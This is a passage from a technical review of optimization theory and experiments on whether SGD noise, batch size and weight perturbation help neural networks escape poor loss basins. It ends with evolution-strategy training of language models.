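where P₀ and E₀ refer to the random start and Pₜ to time t. The first factor stays moderate only if α − 1 is at most about 1/ξ, which makes the exponent of P₀(B) about 1/ξ as well. Ignoring constants, an event with probability δ at the start has a probability of at most about δ^(1/ξ) later. With ξ = 1,000, an initial probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ allows a later probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With ξ = 100, it allows only e⁻¹⁰⁰.

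The event that matters is that λ falls below a fixed multiple of N. At a random start, its probability is at most about exp(−N/(n ln n)), so at later times it is at most about exp(−N/(ξn ln n)). The network therefore has to be wider than about ξn, up to logarithmic factors, which is the theorem's condition on width. The condition on temperature is that ξ is at least of order n. The average loss at time t is then at most

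f∞ + (f₀ − f∞)·exp(−cNt/n)

where f₀ is the average loss at the start, c is a constant, and f∞ is a floor that stays above zero. For two-layer networks with standard scaling, the floor is about n/ξ, plus a term that is negligible when the network is wide enough.

The size of the floor comes from balancing the noise against the gradient. Noise raises the average loss at the rate tr H/ξ, where H is the Hessian. When the errors are small, tr H is about tr K/n, which is of order N because each |∇hᵢ|² is of order N. The gradient lowers the loss at a rate of order (N/n)·f. The two rates are equal when f is about n/ξ, which does not depend on N, so a wider network does not lower this part of the floor. For deep networks the proof gives a floor of n²/ξ, because its bound on the curvature of the network's outputs is larger by a factor of n.

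Suppose that there are 1,000 examples and the goal is a floor of 0.1. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the requirements are as follows.

| | Two-layer network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature ξ | 10⁴ | 10⁷ |
| Width with noise | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| Width in noiseless theorems, which reach zero loss | 10⁵ | 10⁶, in one layer |

Some condition on temperature is necessary. An earlier result shows that when ξ is much smaller than n, the average loss on new data is at most slightly higher than the training loss. If the labels are random, no network can predict them on new data, so the training loss must stay high too. Any theorem that allows arbitrary labels therefore needs ξ to grow at least in proportion to n.

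### Whether the theorem shows an escape

The theorem's bound on the average loss falls from the start, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature, and it includes no waiting time or barrier height. Escape over a barrier would take exponentially longer as ξ grows, so the theorem does not show the optimizer leaving a basin.

Tsipory and colleagues use noise to keep the weights' distribution close to the initial one, which keeps the kernel K well conditioned. Stronger noise does this better, so a narrower network suffices, but it also raises the loss floor. They suggest that noise serves "to escape rare-event regions while the loss is large", but their proof only bounds the probability of being in such regions at any given time. Spurious minima can lie only where K is nearly singular. If a run reaches such a region, the proof adds its loss there to the floor and does not show that the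 run escapes.

A stronger result holds for two-layer networks. If the noise stops after a suitable time and training continues without it, the loss reaches zero with high probability. When the noise stops, the loss is at most K′ times the floor with probability at least 1 − 2/K′, for any K′ above 2. If that loss is small enough, noiseless descent brings it to zero before the weights move far enough to change the kernel too much. With standard scaling, ξ of order n and N of order n², the proof allows K′ to be about √n divided by the number of input coordinates. With a million examples and 10 coordinates, K′ is about 100, so the chance of failure is about 2%. Inputs with more coordinates need a wider network.

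In the main experiment, a two-layer network with 160,000 hidden neurons learned ten images of handwritten digits. The training loss levelled off at a value proportional to 1/ξ, as the theorem predicts. The gradients of the outputs also turned far from their initial directions, which Tsipory and colleagues take as evidence against lazy training. This evidence is weak, because noise and weight decay alone would eventually replace the initial weights with unrelated random ones, which would turn the gradients even without any learning.

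The method also fails under the scaling used in the mean-field theorems for very wide two-layer networks, where the features do change. Under that scaling, it would require ξ to be at least about nN and N to be at least about ξn, and these conditions cannot both hold.

### Spurious minima in deep networks

Training can converge from a random start even when the landscape has spurious minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proves that, for almost every nonlinear activation function and three or more training examples, some choice of labels creates spurious minima, including in networks with several hidden layers. For sigmoid activations, spurious minima exist even when the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, and for a set of labels with positive volume, so slightly changing the labels need not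 remove them. Adding neurons, which removed the problem in Safran and Shamir's experiments, therefore does not always work for a finite dataset. The theorem does not give the depth of these basins or how often training ends in them, so it gives no escape times.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to practical networks. Its theorem covers gradient descent without noise on many architectures, including transformers, and does not require the weights to stay near their starting values. It does require one layer near the output to have more neurons than the number of training examples times the number of outputs. From almost every starting point, and with a small enough step size, gradient descent then reaches a region where the gradient is small.

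Wang also proves that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, except within a set of zero volume. Gradient descent can still start outside that set and approach a spurious minimum inside it, because the basin around a single point has volume even though the point itself has none. In that case, λ shrinks towards zero along the way.

### Deep linear networks and saddles without negative curvature

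In deep linear networks, every local minimum is global. According to Furman and colleagues, Baldi and Hornik proved this for two layers in 1989, and Kawaguchi later extended it to any depth. Every other point with zero gradient is a saddle, so SGD never has to escape a suboptimal basin. But with three or more layers, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature.

The simplest example has one weight per layer and the loss ½·(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_M)², where M is the number of layers. Near the origin, the loss is about ½ − w₁w₂⋯w_M. With two layers, it curves downward along the line w₁ = w₂. With three layers, it has no second-order terms, so the Hessian at the origin is zero.

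If all the weights in an M-layer network equal a small value w, each step adds about η·w^(M − 1) to each weight. With η = 0.01 and a start at w = 0.01, the weights take about 460 steps to reach a size of order 1 with two layers, 10,000 with three and 500,000 with four. Starting at 0.001 adds about 230 steps with two layers, but takes 10 times as long with three and 100 times as long with four. With three or more layers, the saddle is degenerate and does not amplify a small displacement exponentially, so the escape time depends strongly on the size of the displacement.

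In a deep linear network, sampling noise is weak near the saddle at the origin, where it would be needed to push the weights away. Each example's gradient with respect to a layer contains the product of the other layers' weights, so near the origin the noise shrinks along with the average gradient. Langevin noise does not shrink and could push the weights away from the saddle.

Corlouer and colleagues worked out the effect of sampling noise by splitting the target linear map into independent components, ordered by strength. Noiseless descent from small weights learns the strongest component first and pauses near a saddle before each new one. Assuming the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, the noise along a component peaks shortly before the network has fully learned it, then fades to zero if the labels contain no errors. In an experiment with six layers, SGD learned the components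 in the same order as noiseless descent but took longer.

### Benign landscapes and the cost of noise

Furman and colleagues study *tree tensor networks*, which extend deep linear networks by letting each part multiply signals from several others, so the network can compute some logical formulas. They prove that every local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function. Noiseless descent with very small steps preserves this smallest-norm property, and a penalty on large weights produces it. They assume squared error over all possible inputs and a target the network can represent.

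Without the condition on the norm, spurious minima can exist. One example has a loss of 0.5 and weights with a squared norm of 14, although weights with a squared norm of 8 compute the same function. But Furman and colleagues also prove that from any point with loss above zero, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. The spurious minimum therefore lies on a level stretch that eventually leads down, so its basin has zero depth. Gradient descent without noise stops there, but with Langevin noise the weights can drift along the level stretch and escape without having to climb.

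From these results, Furman and colleagues argue that noise is "a costly and indirect mechanism" for leaving a bad basin, and that it is much better to have no such basin. Stronger noise shortens the wait at a high barrier, but it also pushes the parameters towards higher loss and weakens the pull of the gradient. The argument uses the standard escape-time law for noise that is equally strong everywhere, an assumption they call unrealistic. SGD's noise is often stronger where the loss is higher, which makes some escapes easier. They accept that noise may be needed when a landscape is only approximately benign.

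Training can be slow even without basins. Tree tensor networks can represent the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones among b input bits is odd or even. No method that relies on average gradients of limited precision can learn every parity function on subsets of the bits in a number of steps polynomial in b, and related results cover SGD with moderate batch sizes. Furman and colleagues identify a possible cause, a half-trained point where every weight is ½. Moving a small distance D from that point lowers the loss by at most a constant times D^(b/2 + 1). With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so moving 0.1 lowers the loss by at most 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. Noise that helps SGD cross barriers does little here because there is no barrier to cross.

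### Perturbing every weight of a wide network

Perturbing the weights was enough to remove the trap in the two-layer convolutional network that Zhou and colleagues studied. Orvieto, Raj and colleagues (2023) explain a problem that displacing all the weights at once causes in wide networks, in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*.

Take a two-layer linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and N hidden neurons. Displacing both matrices by s times random Gaussian matrices E₁ and E₂ turns the product W₂W₁ into

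W₂W₁ + s·(W₂E₁ + E₂W₁) + s²·E₂E₁

Each entry of E₂E₁ is a sum of N independent random products, so its variance is N. The last term therefore adds an error of variance s⁴N to the output. The middle terms do not grow with N, because the weights in a wide network are small enough to keep the total size of W₁ and W₂ fixed.

For a single output and an input of length 1, suppose that s = 0.1 and that the middle terms contribute a variance of 0.02. The last term contributes 0.01 with 100 neurons, but with 10,000 neurons it contributes 1, fifty times as much as the middle terms. This is because the output weights in the larger network are only about 0.01 each, so a displacement of 0.1 is about ten times their size.

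For a linear network, the extra term raises the smoothed loss by the same amount everywhere, so it does not move the minimum. But it harms the individual steps, because each gradient is proportional to the error of the displaced network, and most of that error is now random. Orvieto and colleagues show that the variance also explodes for ReLU networks and deep networks.

Their remedy is to displace one layer at a time. At each step the optimizer picks one of the M layers at random and displaces only that layer, by √M·s instead of s. The product E₂E₁ then never appears, because no step displaces both matrices. The larger displacement makes up for the fact that each layer has its turn only once in M steps on average, so the middle terms contribute as much as before. For squared error, the smoothed loss is then approximately

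f + (s²/2n)·tr K

where K is again the neural tangent kernel, and for linear networks this formula is exact. The penalty favours networks whose outputs react little to changes in the weights. This result describes a preference among solutions when s is small. It does not show that smoothing removes any basin of a deep network.

The experiments measured test accuracy and did not test for escapes. On an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, displacing all the weights at once lowered accuracy when s exceeded 0.1. Displacing one layer at a time raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points over a baseline of about 94.4%.

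### Two-layer and deep results compared

None of the proofs for deep networks in the table below shows noise carrying the optimizer out of a basin.

| Result | Main assumption | Role of the noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer: Zhou and colleagues | One convolutional filter and a matching teacher | Displaces the weights and removes the trap | Reaches the global optimum |
| Two-layer: Chizat; Nitanda and colleagues | Infinite width; smooth, bounded neurons | Guarantees a rate of convergence | Reaches the optimum of a regularized loss |
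| Two-layer: Du and colleagues | Very large width, no parallel inputs | None | Zero training loss |
| Two-layer: Tsipory and colleagues | Width of order n² | Keeps the kernel well conditioned, then stops | Zero training loss with high probability |
| Deep: *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* | Very large width | None | Zero training loss |
| Deep: Tsipory and colleagues | Width of order n³ | Keeps the kernel well conditioned | Average loss falls to a floor above zero |
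| Deep: Wang | One layer wider than examples times outputs | None | Gets close to a point with zero gradient |
| Deep linear: Corlouer and colleagues | Balanced and aligned layers | Changes the timing of each stage | Learns components in the same order as without noise |

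## Experiments that train networks with more and with less noise

For practical networks, the evidence has to come from training runs rather than proofs. The usual experiment is to train the same network with small and large batches and compare the results. This comparison is difficult to interpret because the batch size affects more than the noise.

### What an experiment has to hold fixed

A run of S steps with batch size B processes B·S examples. Doubling B therefore means either processing twice as many examples or taking half as many steps, and the two choices can give opposite results.

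A short calculation gives the result to expect if noise is only a nuisance. Suppose that the curvature is at most L, the gradient has length G, and the noise of a single example has a mean squared length of V. A step of size η then lowers the loss, on average, by at least

η·G² − (L/2)·η²·(G² + V/B)

With the best step size, this is G²/(2L) divided by 1 + B₀/B, where B₀ = V/G² is the *noise scale*, the batch size at which the noise is about as large as the gradient. If G and V stay roughly constant and descent without noise takes S₀ steps, SGD takes S₀·(1 + B₀/B) steps and uses S₀·(B + B₀) examples. With S₀ and B₀ both equal to 1,000, SGD requires the following numbers of steps and examples.

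| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |

The noise in this calculation does nothing useful, yet smaller batches still do better than larger ones after the same number of examples. Larger batches do better after the same number of steps. A small batch doing better in an experiment is therefore evidence that noise helps if the runs are compared at an equal number of steps, but not if they are compared at an equal number of examples.

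*Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) compares batch sizes for LoRA, a method that adapts a large model by training small added matrices. When every run took 200 steps, larger batches mostly gave better results, with diminishing returns, because they covered more data. At a batch size of 512, a run made about one full pass through the 100,000 examples. When every run saw the same number of examples instead, larger batches did worse, partly because those runs made too few updates.

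The step size matters as well. In the table's example, the best step for a batch of 10,000 is ten times as long as for a batch of 100, so using the same step size for both puts one at a disadvantage. Tuning can matter even more. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier with ordinary SGD on a fixed dataset and raised its accuracy from 84.3% to 90.1% by changing the standard training settings. This gain from tuning alone is larger than any gap between small and large batches that Keskar and colleagues reported.

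Even a fair comparison of final scores cannot show that a run left a basin. Two runs from the same starting point may never have been in the same basin, and a run with a better test score may have a higher training loss. To test for escape, an experimenter has to find a point where noiseless descent stops at a high loss, turn on the noise without changing the step size, and check whether the optimizer crosses a barrier to a lower loss. Researchers have turned on noise in this way to study fast escape from sharp minima, but those minima already had a loss near zero.

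### Small batches in online and offline training

Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps, which removes the main confound. They trained three networks, each in an online and an offline version.

| Network | Online data | Offline data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images |
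| ConvNeXt-T, a newer image classifier | ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs | 128,000 of these photographs |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a large collection of web text | about 100 million tokens (word pieces) |

Offline, runs with larger batches improved faster at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than runs with smaller batches. Online, runs with less noise had lower loss at every number of steps. The researchers averaged each result over at least four runs.

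The online result matches the calculation for noise that has no benefit. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the ResNet-18 curves against the number of examples, the order reversed and larger batches looked worse in both online and offline training. A reader who saw only that plot could conclude that noise helps in both settings.

The offline experiment is evidence that noise leads to better networks, because small batches gave a lower loss on new data than large batches after the same number of steps. Vyas and colleagues describe the large-batch runs as stuck in worse local minima. But their curves show the loss on new data, which also stops improving when a network begins to memorize its training set, even if its training loss is still falling. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the large-batch runs were trapped or overfitting.

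ImageNet is also an imperfect test of online training. The online runs made ten passes over the photographs with random crops and flips, so the network saw ten altered versions of each one. The other two networks saw each example only once.

Vyas and colleagues found that a little weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, lowered the test loss of online training on CIFAR-5m. Some kinds of regularization can therefore help even a network that never repeats an example and so cannot overfit it, but noise does not seem to be one of them.

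### Lowering the noise midway

A run with small batches might have a higher loss because it took a different route to a worse region, or because it is on the same route as the other runs with extra scatter. Vyas and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by changing the batch size during training.

In the language-model test, one run used batches of 512 sequences throughout. Another used batches of 64 for the first 2,880 steps, 60% of its training, and then switched to 512 with the same step size. Its loss dropped sharply after the switch. From then on, its curve was almost the same as that of the low-noise run, but shifted to the right because the noisy phase had slowed its progress. On CIFAR-5m, the two curves coincided even without a shift.

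A bowl-shaped region would produce this quick drop. In a quadratic basin, scatter raises the average loss in proportion to ησ², and a batch eight times as large removes seven-eighths of that increase. This takes only a few steps in the steep directions, where most of the extra loss comes from. Vyas and colleagues also prove that, on a quadratic loss with added Gaussian noise, more noise raises SGD's average loss but does not change its average position.

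Switching from low to high noise had the opposite effect. Cutting the batch size of a low-noise language-model run from 512 to 64 after 960 steps made the loss jump and then follow a shifted copy of the high-noise curve.

Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also compared predictions using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' output probabilities, averaged over test data. The baseline was the distance between two low-noise runs with different random starts. At the same loss, a high-noise run and a low-noise run were farther apart than this baseline. Shortly after the high-noise run switched to large batches, the distance fell to almost exactly the baseline. This happened on both CIFAR-5m and C4, for switches at several points in training. On CIFAR-5m, it also happened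 when both runs started from the same weights.

The run that switched did not end below the run with low noise throughout, as it would have if early noise had carried the network into a better basin. This is strong evidence that small batches have no lasting advantage in these online settings. The test is less informative about barriers, because batches of 512 are still noisy. Both runs might have crossed the same barriers, and some noise might still be necessary. Vyas and colleagues make no claim about the positions of the weights, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

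### Whether the path crosses barriers

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues looked for barriers directly. After each step, they computed the loss on the whole training set at ten evenly spaced points between the old and new weights, and counted a barrier whenever the loss at one of these points was higher than at both ends. The table gives the number of barriers in one epoch of 450 steps.

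| Network and data | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0 | 3 | 5 | not measured |

Even late in training, fewer than 6% of the steps crossed a barrier, and those barriers were low compared with the loss at the time.

Between most pairs of successive points, the loss fell and then rose again. Xing and colleagues conclude that SGD moves along a valley by bouncing between its walls, above the floor. The step size sets the height. In the first epoch of VGG-11, the average height above the lowest point of each step was 0.063 with a step size of 0.1 and 0.010 with a step size of 0.05. The batch size affects how far the optimizer travels. With the full gradient, successive steps pointed in almost opposite directions after about 20 steps, so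 the optimizer kept bouncing in the same place. With batches of 100, it turned back less, and after 40 steps it was 1.7 units from its starting point, compared with 1.4 for the full gradient.

They also found that the height of the valley floor goes up and down along SGD's path, and argue that SGD passes above these bumps without having to climb over them. This interpretation is less certain, because each "floor" is only the lowest point along the line of a single step. A noisy step can move the weights sideways and raise the lowest point of the next line, even in a perfectly smooth valley.

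The barrier count also misses some escapes. An optimizer that climbs slowly to a pass crosses the ridge in one small step, which also moves the weights in thousands of other directions. If the loss curves upward along most of those directions, it can fall and then rise over the whole step, which hides the ridge. The count is good evidence against frequent jumps over high barriers, but it cannot rule out gradual climbs. Its result is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that the negative gradient almost always pointed towards the weights reached at the end of the run.

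An experiment with artificial noise comes closer to testing escape. Xing and colleagues trained VGG-11 with the full gradient plus Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Even a small amount of this noise led to higher training loss and lower accuracy than no noise. The noisy runs got stuck, and neither reducing the step size nor switching to noiseless descent lowered the loss further, but switching to mini-batch SGD did.

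SGD therefore made progress from a point where noiseless descent had stalled, although the experiment does not show a barrier there. The weights of the stuck networks had norms of 369 and 443, compared with 87 after noiseless training. If the network normalizes the signals between its layers, as many image classifiers do, multiplying the weights by c leaves its output unchanged but divides the gradient by c. The same step size then changes the network c² times more slowly, which is roughly 18 to 26 times here. Noiseless descent might have been moving very slowly through a flat region, while the larger gradients of individual batches still moved the weights.

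### Training without any noise

Geiping and colleagues tested whether small batches are necessary for high accuracy by trying to match them with a noiseless method for training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their baseline was SGD with a batch size of 128. They then computed the gradient on all 50,000 images at every step and changed the training procedure one piece at a time.

| Training procedure | Passes through the data | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
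|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full gradient, other settings unchanged | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the length of each gradient added | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and doubled step size added | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on smaller blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

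The first full-gradient run scored 20 percentage points below SGD, but it also took only 1/390 as many steps, so the gap overstates the benefit of noise. Training longer and limiting the gradient's length removed most of the gap.

The gradient penalty replaces an average effect of SGD's noise. Earlier work had shown that over one pass through the data, with a moderately small step size, the average path of SGD approximately follows noiseless descent on

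f + (η/4) × (the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradients)

SGD implicitly adds a small penalty on the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradients. This mean equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the mean squared length of the noise, so SGD tends slightly toward places where its own noise is weak. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty to the loss explicitly, computing it on fixed blocks of images. Adding it to ordinary SGD as well raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which suggests that SGD already has much of the penalty's effect.

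The runs in the table still altered the images at random. To remove this last source of noise, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained both methods on this fixed set. The full-gradient method reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%. The full-gradient method also came within about half a point of SGD, or beat it, on ResNet-50, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, with one setting changed for VGG-16.

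Simple forms of noise did not replace the noise from mini-batches. With the settings of the run that reached 75.42%, adding noise to the full gradient lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by noise raised it only to 79.25%. This agrees with *A Walk with SGD*, where noise of equal size in every direction also failed to replace mini-batch noise.

The training loss matters more for the escape claim. After Geiping and colleagues limited the gradient length, the full-gradient run reached about the same training loss as SGD. Noiseless training did not get trapped at a high loss, so in this network it did not need noise to escape a bad basin. However, the steps were too large to approximate ideal descent. The loss repeatedly spiked and recovered, as happens when the step size is near the limit of stability, and this overshooting can move an optimizer out of a sharp basin without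 noise. The experiment shows that sampling noise is unnecessary on CIFAR-10, though training without it took ten times as many passes through the data. It doesn't show that descent with very small steps would do as well.

### Displacing the weights on purpose

Deliberately perturbing the weights tests the smoothing claim more directly than changing the batch size, because the experimenter chooses the smoothing radius. Mishchenko and Stich (2023), in *Noise Injection Irons Out Local Minima and Saddle Points*, treat injected noise as a smoothing operator and give convergence guarantees for SGD on the smoothed loss. In their experiments, Gaussian smoothing worked "really well" for two-layer networks, but the benefit did not carry over to deeper ones.

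Depth is a likely cause. Suppose that each layer of a linear network preserves the length of its input, and that displacing its weights adds a random signal with a tenth of the input's squared length. After M layers, the random part of the output has 1.1^M − 1 times the squared length of the true output. This ratio is 0.21 for two layers but 5.7 for 20, so a radius that adds a small error to a two-layer network's output can add an error larger than the true output in a deep one. A smaller radius avoids this but also smooths less. Width can cause a similar problem, the variance explosion that Orvieto and colleagues found when they displaced all the weights at once.

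A different explanation is that deeper networks had less to gain from smoothing, which helps only when the optimizer is stuck. Small two-layer networks can have spurious minima that trap noiseless descent, whereas the full-gradient runs on CIFAR-10 reached the same training loss as SGD. Both explanations could be true, and an experiment could separate them by first checking whether noiseless descent gets stuck in the deep network and then giving each layer its own smoothing radius.

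In *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) took a ResNet-34 already trained to classify images and trained it further on three new tasks: recognizing aircraft, indoor scenes and signs of eye disease. Plain weight perturbation, with s between 0.008 and 0.012, improved test accuracy over SGD by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, about as much as the results varied from run to run.

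Zhang and colleagues then computed the gradient at both x + s·u and x − s·u and averaged the two. Expanding the gradient shows what this changes:

∇f(x + s·u) = ∇f(x) + s·H·u + (s²/2)·∇(uᵀHu) + …

The term s·H·u averages to zero but is large in any single step. Averaging over u and −u cancels it but keeps the last term, whose average is the gradient of the curvature penalty (s²/2)·tr H.

| Task | SGD | Weight perturbation, one side | Weight perturbation, both sides |
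|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 59.8% | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| Indoor scenes | 76.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| Eye disease | 61.7% | 62.3% | 66.6% |

Both versions descend on the same smoothed function on average, so the difference between them must come from the randomness of the steps. The version with less randomness did better. The comparison with SGD is harder to interpret because the two-sided method computes at least two gradients per step.

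The gains also do not seem to come from escaping poor basins. SGD reached 100% training accuracy on all three tasks, so it was not trapped in a poor basin of the training loss. The two-sided method reached only about 96% training accuracy on two of the tasks and still did better on new images. The gap between the smoothed and the original loss at the trained weights matched (s²/2)·tr H to within 3%, so at radii this small, smoothing mainly penalizes curvature.

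Bisla, Wang and Choromanska (2022), in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima*, tested which measure of sharpness best predicts the gap between a network's results on training data and on new data. They trained 2,916 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, step size, width and four other settings, and stopped each run at a training loss of about 0.01. The smoothed loss at the final weights had the highest rank correlation with the gap, 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the trace of the Hessian and 0.42 for its largest eigenvalue. The correlation was almost 1 when only the batch size varied, but −0.76 when only the width varied, because wider networks tended to have smaller gaps despite looking sharper.

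Bisla and colleagues then trained networks on the smoothed loss, averaging the gradients at several displaced points, and got better accuracy than with SGD. The correlation study compared only networks with nearly the same low training loss. It provides little evidence about escape, because the researchers discarded every run that failed to reach the target loss, including any that were trapped.

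*Improved Performance of Stochastic Gradients with Gaussian Smoothing* (2023) derives formulas for smoothed fully connected and convolutional networks, so training does not have to sample random displacements. It reports that smoothing helped. If sampling error caused the failure in deep networks, using these formulas should avoid that failure.

*Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) added Gaussian noise to the gradients and reduced it during training. It reports lower training loss for very deep fully connected networks and for special architectures that answer questions or learn algorithms. Lower training loss is better evidence for the escape claim than higher test accuracy, since it shows that the noise helped the optimizer fit the training data. But the noise could also have lowered the loss by moving the optimizer faster through flat regions or past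 saddle points. Xing and colleagues note that this study added its noise on top of the sampling noise, whereas their own noisy runs had no sampling noise, which may explain why the results disagree.

### What recent studies of batch size have changed

Most of the experiments above trained image classifiers, many of them with SGD on a fixed dataset. Large language models mostly train online and with other optimizers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended the comparison to these conditions.

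Experiments on language models support the finding that noise does not help in online training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) trained models with 600 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Small batches did worse than large ones at both sizes, and a schedule that adapted the batch size during training did better than either. The schedule changed the step size along with the batch size, so the study does not isolate the effect of noise.

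Small batches did worse here even though they took more steps on the same data, which the calculation with a perfectly tuned step size does not predict. A fixed step size can explain this result. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) makes a similar calculation with the same step size at every batch size. In that calculation, the noise below a certain batch size raises the loss as fast as the gradient lowers it, and no number of steps is enough. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found such a limit in practice for language models that generate text by removing noise. For a given model and target loss, batches below a certain size could not reach the target, even with a well-tuned step size.

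The choice of optimizer complicates these comparisons. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a language model on 1.7 billion tokens with batches of 128,000 to 2 million tokens, and retuned five optimizers at each batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million Shampoo came first and SOAP third. An experiment that compares small and large batches with a single optimizer may therefore measure how well the optimizer suits each batch size.

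Their results are also evidence against treating η/B as a temperature that determines the outcome. They tested rules for adjusting the settings of a third optimizer, Muon, as the batch size grows. One rule keeps the random process that approximates training unchanged, which requires a step size proportional to B. On the language model, this rule did worse than leaving all settings unchanged once the batch reached 1 million tokens. Of 216 rules, the best overall kept the step sizes fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to B. For an image classifier trained online on CIFAR-5m, the best of 648 rules instead raised the step sizes in proportion to √B.

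Dang and colleagues explain these differences without any basins to escape. They consider a bowl-shaped loss whose curvature and noise differ by direction. A sharp direction with little noise needs steps that grow with the batch size B, while a flat, noisy direction needs steps that grow only with √B, so no single rule suits both. They prove that on such a bowl with two parameters, well-tuned SGD can beat Newton's method at a batch size of 1 and lose to it at a very large batch size. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature. An effect of batch size on the final loss is therefore not evidence of local minima.

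They then looked for the same pattern in the language model. From several points in a run with batches of 128,000 tokens, they started branches with batches 16 times as large and steps four times as long. The branches had a higher loss than the original run after the same amount of data. When they kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, 35% to 59.5% of the gap disappeared for branches that started in the first three-quarters of training. Keeping them in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. The large-batch branches took 64 steps where the original run took 1,024, so even with longer steps the branches could travel only about a quarter as far, and they fell behind most in the sharp directions. The experiment measures the loss soon after the switch, so its results are about local progress.

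Researchers have also become less sure that the loss alone determines whether noise is useful. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) points out that a shortage of good data is making repeated passes more common in language-model training, so the offline results may become relevant again. Even after a single pass, the sharpness of the solution seems to affect how much a model's performance drops when engineers store its weights at lower precision, and how much it forgets when it trains on something new.

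Cattaneo and Shigida calculate how noise changes the preference of an optimizer that remembers earlier gradients. For SGD with momentum β, the average path approximately follows noiseless descent on

f + η·β/(2(1 − β)²)·|∇f|² + η·β/(2(1 − β)(1 + β))·V/B

The last term penalizes noise and shrinks as the batch size B grows. Its ratio to the middle term is (B₀/B)·(1 − β)/(1 + β), so with β = 0.9 it exceeds the middle term only when B is less than 1/19 of the noise scale B₀.

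Adam has two memory settings, β₁ for the gradient and β₂ for its square, usually set to 0.9 and 0.999. The calculation predicts that with large batches, a longer memory for the square pushes the network towards sharper regions, so β₂ should be close to β₁. With small batches, noise should reverse this effect, so the usual values make sense. The predicted reversal happens at a batch size related to B₀. Small language models trained on repeated data, and a larger one trained in a single pass, behaved as predicted. Noise can thus affect the kind of solution found even in single-pass training, although its effect depends on the optimizer's settings and need not involve escaping a basin.

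## Random-direction training of large language models

On average, a step of random-direction search is exactly a gradient-descent step on the smoothed function, so the method is a natural way to study the benefits of smoothing in a large network. In 2025, researchers found that it works on language models with billions of parameters, using only about 30 random directions per step. Such models had seemed out of reach because the error in each step grows with the number of parameters d.

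### One training step

An *evolution strategy* improves a model by comparing slightly altered copies of it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied one to language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. Their method starts from a model already trained on text and repeats four steps.

1. Make K copies of the model and add s times an independent standard Gaussian number to every weight of every copy.
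2. Let each copy answer the same batch of problems, always choosing the likeliest next token, and give it a score R for its answers.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is the copy's *z-score*, Z.
4. Multiply each copy's random numbers by its z-score, average over the copies, and move the original weights by η times this average.

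In symbols, with uₖ for the random numbers of copy k,

x ← x + (η/K)·(Z₁u₁ + … + Z_K u_K)

The update has a plus sign because the method maximizes the score. Apart from the rescaling in the third operation, this is the one-sided estimator with the average score as its baseline. The usual factor 1/s is part of η.

The method saves memory because it needs no gradients and can regenerate its random numbers from a seed instead of storing them. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues trained networks this way to play Atari games and solve control tasks. The networks had at most a few million weights, and the populations had 10,000 copies or more.

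### Results against reinforcement learning

The standard way to improve a language model on problems with checkable answers is reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to each problem, and a gradient step makes the better ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO) on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

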